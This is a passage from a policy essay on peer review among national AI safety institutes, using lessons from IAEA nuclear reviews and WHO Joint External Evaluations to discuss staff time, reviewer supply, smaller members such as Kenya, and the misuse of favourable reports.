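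Reviewers also learn from the visits, and the IAEA has places on its teams for newcomers, who can prepare with two online courses. If the AI institutes held ten small reviews in two years, with two newcomers on each team of four, 20 people would have studied another institute's methods closely. But the first teams would have no experienced members, and the IAEA's account of the workshop does not measure how much better regulators work after serving as reviewers.

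Institutes have also discussed exchanging staff. A 2024 British government statement, quoted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), said that institutes wanted to use "a collective pool of expertise" and would explore personnel exchanges. In October 2026 the UK and Canada were still only "exploring" them. A review is easier to arrange because the visitor is away for a week and keeps the same employer. The visitor couldn't learn to run a new kind of test in that time, but could find out who could teach it.

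Shared tools add capacity at very little cost. The UK institute makes its testing software, Inspect, available to everyone. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which is otherwise critical of the network, credits it with sharing evaluation capacity across countries even where they share no authority. At the network's meeting in Seoul, the UK institute presented a new Engineering Playbook. Members can use both without reviewing each other, so a review would add only a little. Reviewers might see where the host's staff struggle with a tool and tell its developers.

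An outside report could bring the largest gain if it persuaded a government to provide money, posts or a clearer mandate. The best evidence comes from nuclear regulation, where reviewers raised the problem of staffing in both the UK and Japan. Among the AI institutes, Kenya's is one that such a report could help. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has a permanent evaluation team and a mandate lasting several years but, on the public record, no computing resources dedicated to evaluation. A finding from foreign reviewers could support a request to Kenya's treasury or to a donor.

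Small reviews are poorly suited to making the case for more funding, because they concentrate on an institute's internal work. But even a review of records can uncover a fact that a finance ministry understands, for example that staff abandoned three of last year's ten evaluations because they ran out of computing time.

### The evidence from health emergencies

Since 2016, countries have reviewed each other's readiness for health emergencies through voluntary Joint External Evaluations, supported by the World Health Organization (WHO). These assess whether a country can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks under the International Health Regulations, the 2005 rules on the international spread of disease. They combine the country's self-assessment with an outside evaluation. Unlike nuclear regulatory reviews, they produce scores, which researchers can compare with what happened later.

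In *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022) found 96 published reports and converted the scores to percentages of the maximum. The median was 50% overall, 75% for high-income countries and 37% for lower-middle-income countries. They could compare the scores of 91 countries with deaths per head from communicable diseases in 2019 and from COVID-19 in the first year of the pandemic.

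Countries with higher scores had fewer deaths from communicable diseases, even after the researchers adjusted for age, wealth, access to health care, democracy and tourism. Each additional percentage point was associated with about 3% fewer deaths, if the model used natural logarithms. For COVID-19, countries with higher scores had significantly more recorded deaths after three months, by about 5% per point. There was no statistically significant relationship at six and twelve months.

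The finding on communicable diseases suggests that the scores measured something real about how countries handle familiar diseases, but it does not show that the evaluations saved lives. The deaths occurred in 2019, soon after most of the evaluations, and countries with good health services would have scored well anyway.

The COVID-19 finding is also open to dispute. A country that tests widely records more of its deaths, so good surveillance could make a well-prepared country look worse. The researchers adjusted for this at twelve months using the share of positive tests, but lacked the data for many countries at the earlier dates. The study covered fewer than half of the world's countries, and those that volunteer may differ from those that do not. Earlier studies disagreed. One found no link between scores and COVID-19 deaths early in the pandemic, and a later one found that higher scores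 went with fewer deaths. Jain and colleagues criticise the first for leaving out important factors and the second for including very few countries in its main analysis.

Still, their explanations matter for AI institutes. The evaluations mostly check whether a country has policies, procedures and systems, because it is harder to show how good these are or whether the country can use them at the speed and scale a pandemic requires. They check whether laboratories can test for known diseases, but not how fast a country can expand testing for a new one. And in 2020 political leaders made many of the decisions that health agencies would have made in a smaller outbreak.

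A review of an AI institute could have the same weakness. Reviewers might approve the written plans and logs of an institute that would be overwhelmed by a new model with unexpected abilities. They could test for this with a timed exercise. On the Monday of the visit, they would name an open-weight model released the week before, and staff would have until Thursday to produce a first assessment of one risk. The assessment would be rough, but the reviewers would see which procedures staff dropped under pressure.

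Institutes hoping for larger budgets will want to know whether evaluations bring in money, but figures on this are harder to find than the scores. Jain and colleagues did not count how many countries later wrote and funded a plan to address their weaknesses. A review committee convened by the WHO to examine how the regulations worked during COVID-19 concluded that much of their content was appropriate but that countries had not done enough to carry it out before the pandemic. This suggests that an outside assessment often fails to produce the spending it calls for, though the committee was judging the regulations as a whole and not only the evaluations.

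### Time and people taken from testing

The most obvious objection to peer review is that institutes have too few people to test all the models that matter. UK AISI acknowledged in February 2026 that evaluators have limited money, people and time. But small reviews would take little staff time. An institute that hosted one every two years would spend about 25 staff days a year on it, and reviewing other institutes would take another 12 to 20. For an institute with 30 staff, the total is less than 1% of working time.

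A review takes up the time of particular people, which the average does not show. Visitors who want to understand the host's cyber tests will need the person who runs them, and that person may be busy testing a model before its release. The host should therefore be able to postpone a visit when a developer hands over a major model, but only once, because another important model will nearly always be on the way.

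Institutes could also reduce the burden of reviews by combining them with other work. EU countries have to host two kinds of international nuclear review every ten years, one of them on radioactive waste. Seven countries held the two back to back, and the IAEA has written guidance on doing so, but Mikulas Turner of the Slovak regulator told the 2023 workshop that no single approach suited everyone. An AI institute could host its reviewers in the same month as a joint testing exercise, when its staff would be preparing test records for other members anyway. If an outside body such as METR had recently examined an incident at the institute, the reviewers could use its findings on containment and choose a different subject.

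Finding enough reviewers would be harder than finding time for the reviews. The UK institute's 100 or more technical staff make up a large part of a field of a few hundred people, so organisers would be tempted to put British officials on every team. This would take little of the UK institute's time, since two British reviewers on each of five teams a year, at eight days each, would spend 80 days in total. But the other members would then see mostly British methods, and reviewers from smaller institutes would get less practice.

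The organisers could recruit reviewers from outside the institutes for some subjects. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, security auditing is a mature profession, and some leading AI developers already hire conventional security auditors. With the necessary clearance, these auditors could check how an institute controls access to confidential models.

France could also supply more reviewers than the small formal structure of its institute suggests. INESIA has no legal personality of its own, according to Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy*. It brings together four existing public bodies, including the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the national testing laboratory LNE. By February 2025, LNE had specialised in measuring AI for more than 15 years and had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations (LNE 2025). Its staff could review test design and records at any institute. But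 those evaluations covered language, image processing and robotics systems, so LNE may have less experience of drawing out dangerous abilities from the newest models. Reviewers for that subject would still have to come from a handful of institutes.

### Institutes that only receive

Large institutes might send the reviewers while small ones only host them. The network's joint testing exercises give some reason to expect this. Adan and colleagues recorded what each of the ten members did in the three published exercises, and found that the leading institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran tests in at least one exercise. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs in any.

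Kenya's role grew between the two exercises. In the multilingual exercise, its staff marked and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the later exercise on agents, they built new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the leading institute ran those tasks and scored them with its own instruments. Adan and colleagues point out that the documents do not show whether Kenya chose this division of work. Canada is a rich country and had a similar role, so money cannot be the whole explanation.

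Adan and colleagues distinguish between setting a test's framework, such as what counts as harm and how to score it, and contributing tasks, data or languages to a framework that others have set. The distinction also applies to peer review, where a Kenyan official could sit on review teams for years and still apply standards written mainly by British and American officials. To avoid this, each member could lead drafting of the standard for one subject. Every country that hosted a review should also supply a reviewer within two years, and the richer members should pay for travel.

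Kenya would be a good choice to lead on tests in languages with little training data. In the exercise on agents, automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A Kenyan reviewer in London might notice that the host had checked its judge model only against English answers, which a British or Australian reviewer could easily miss.

However, a place on a review team would not make a small institute independent. Adan and colleagues also studied twelve AI evaluation projects concerning Africa. Where African researchers controlled the design but not the computing power, data and funding, they achieved at most partial independence. The sample is small, and the researchers acknowledge that the result follows partly from how they define independence. Still, it suggests that the larger members should offer computing time and direct access to models along with the review. Otherwise,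 Kenya would lack the means to carry out the recommendations.

### A favourable report on a weak institute

A favorable report can also protect an institute that does not deserve it. Reviewers praised Japan's nuclear regulator in 2007, less than four years before the Fukushima accident. The risk is greater with small reviews, because a minister could tell parliament that foreign experts had approved the institute when they had reviewed only its record-keeping. Developers could also misuse a report by citing it as proof that the institute's tests of their models were sound.

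The reviewers can make it harder to quote the report selectively. They should list on the first page the subjects they did not examine and the number of evaluations the host withheld, which follows the French paper's advice on stating limitations. They should not give an overall score, because a single number is easy to quote without the limitations. The report could expire two years after the visit, and the team leader could be allowed to correct the host publicly if it misrepresented the findings. A minister could still quote the most flattering sentence, but members of parliament would see the list of unexamined subjects when they opened the report.
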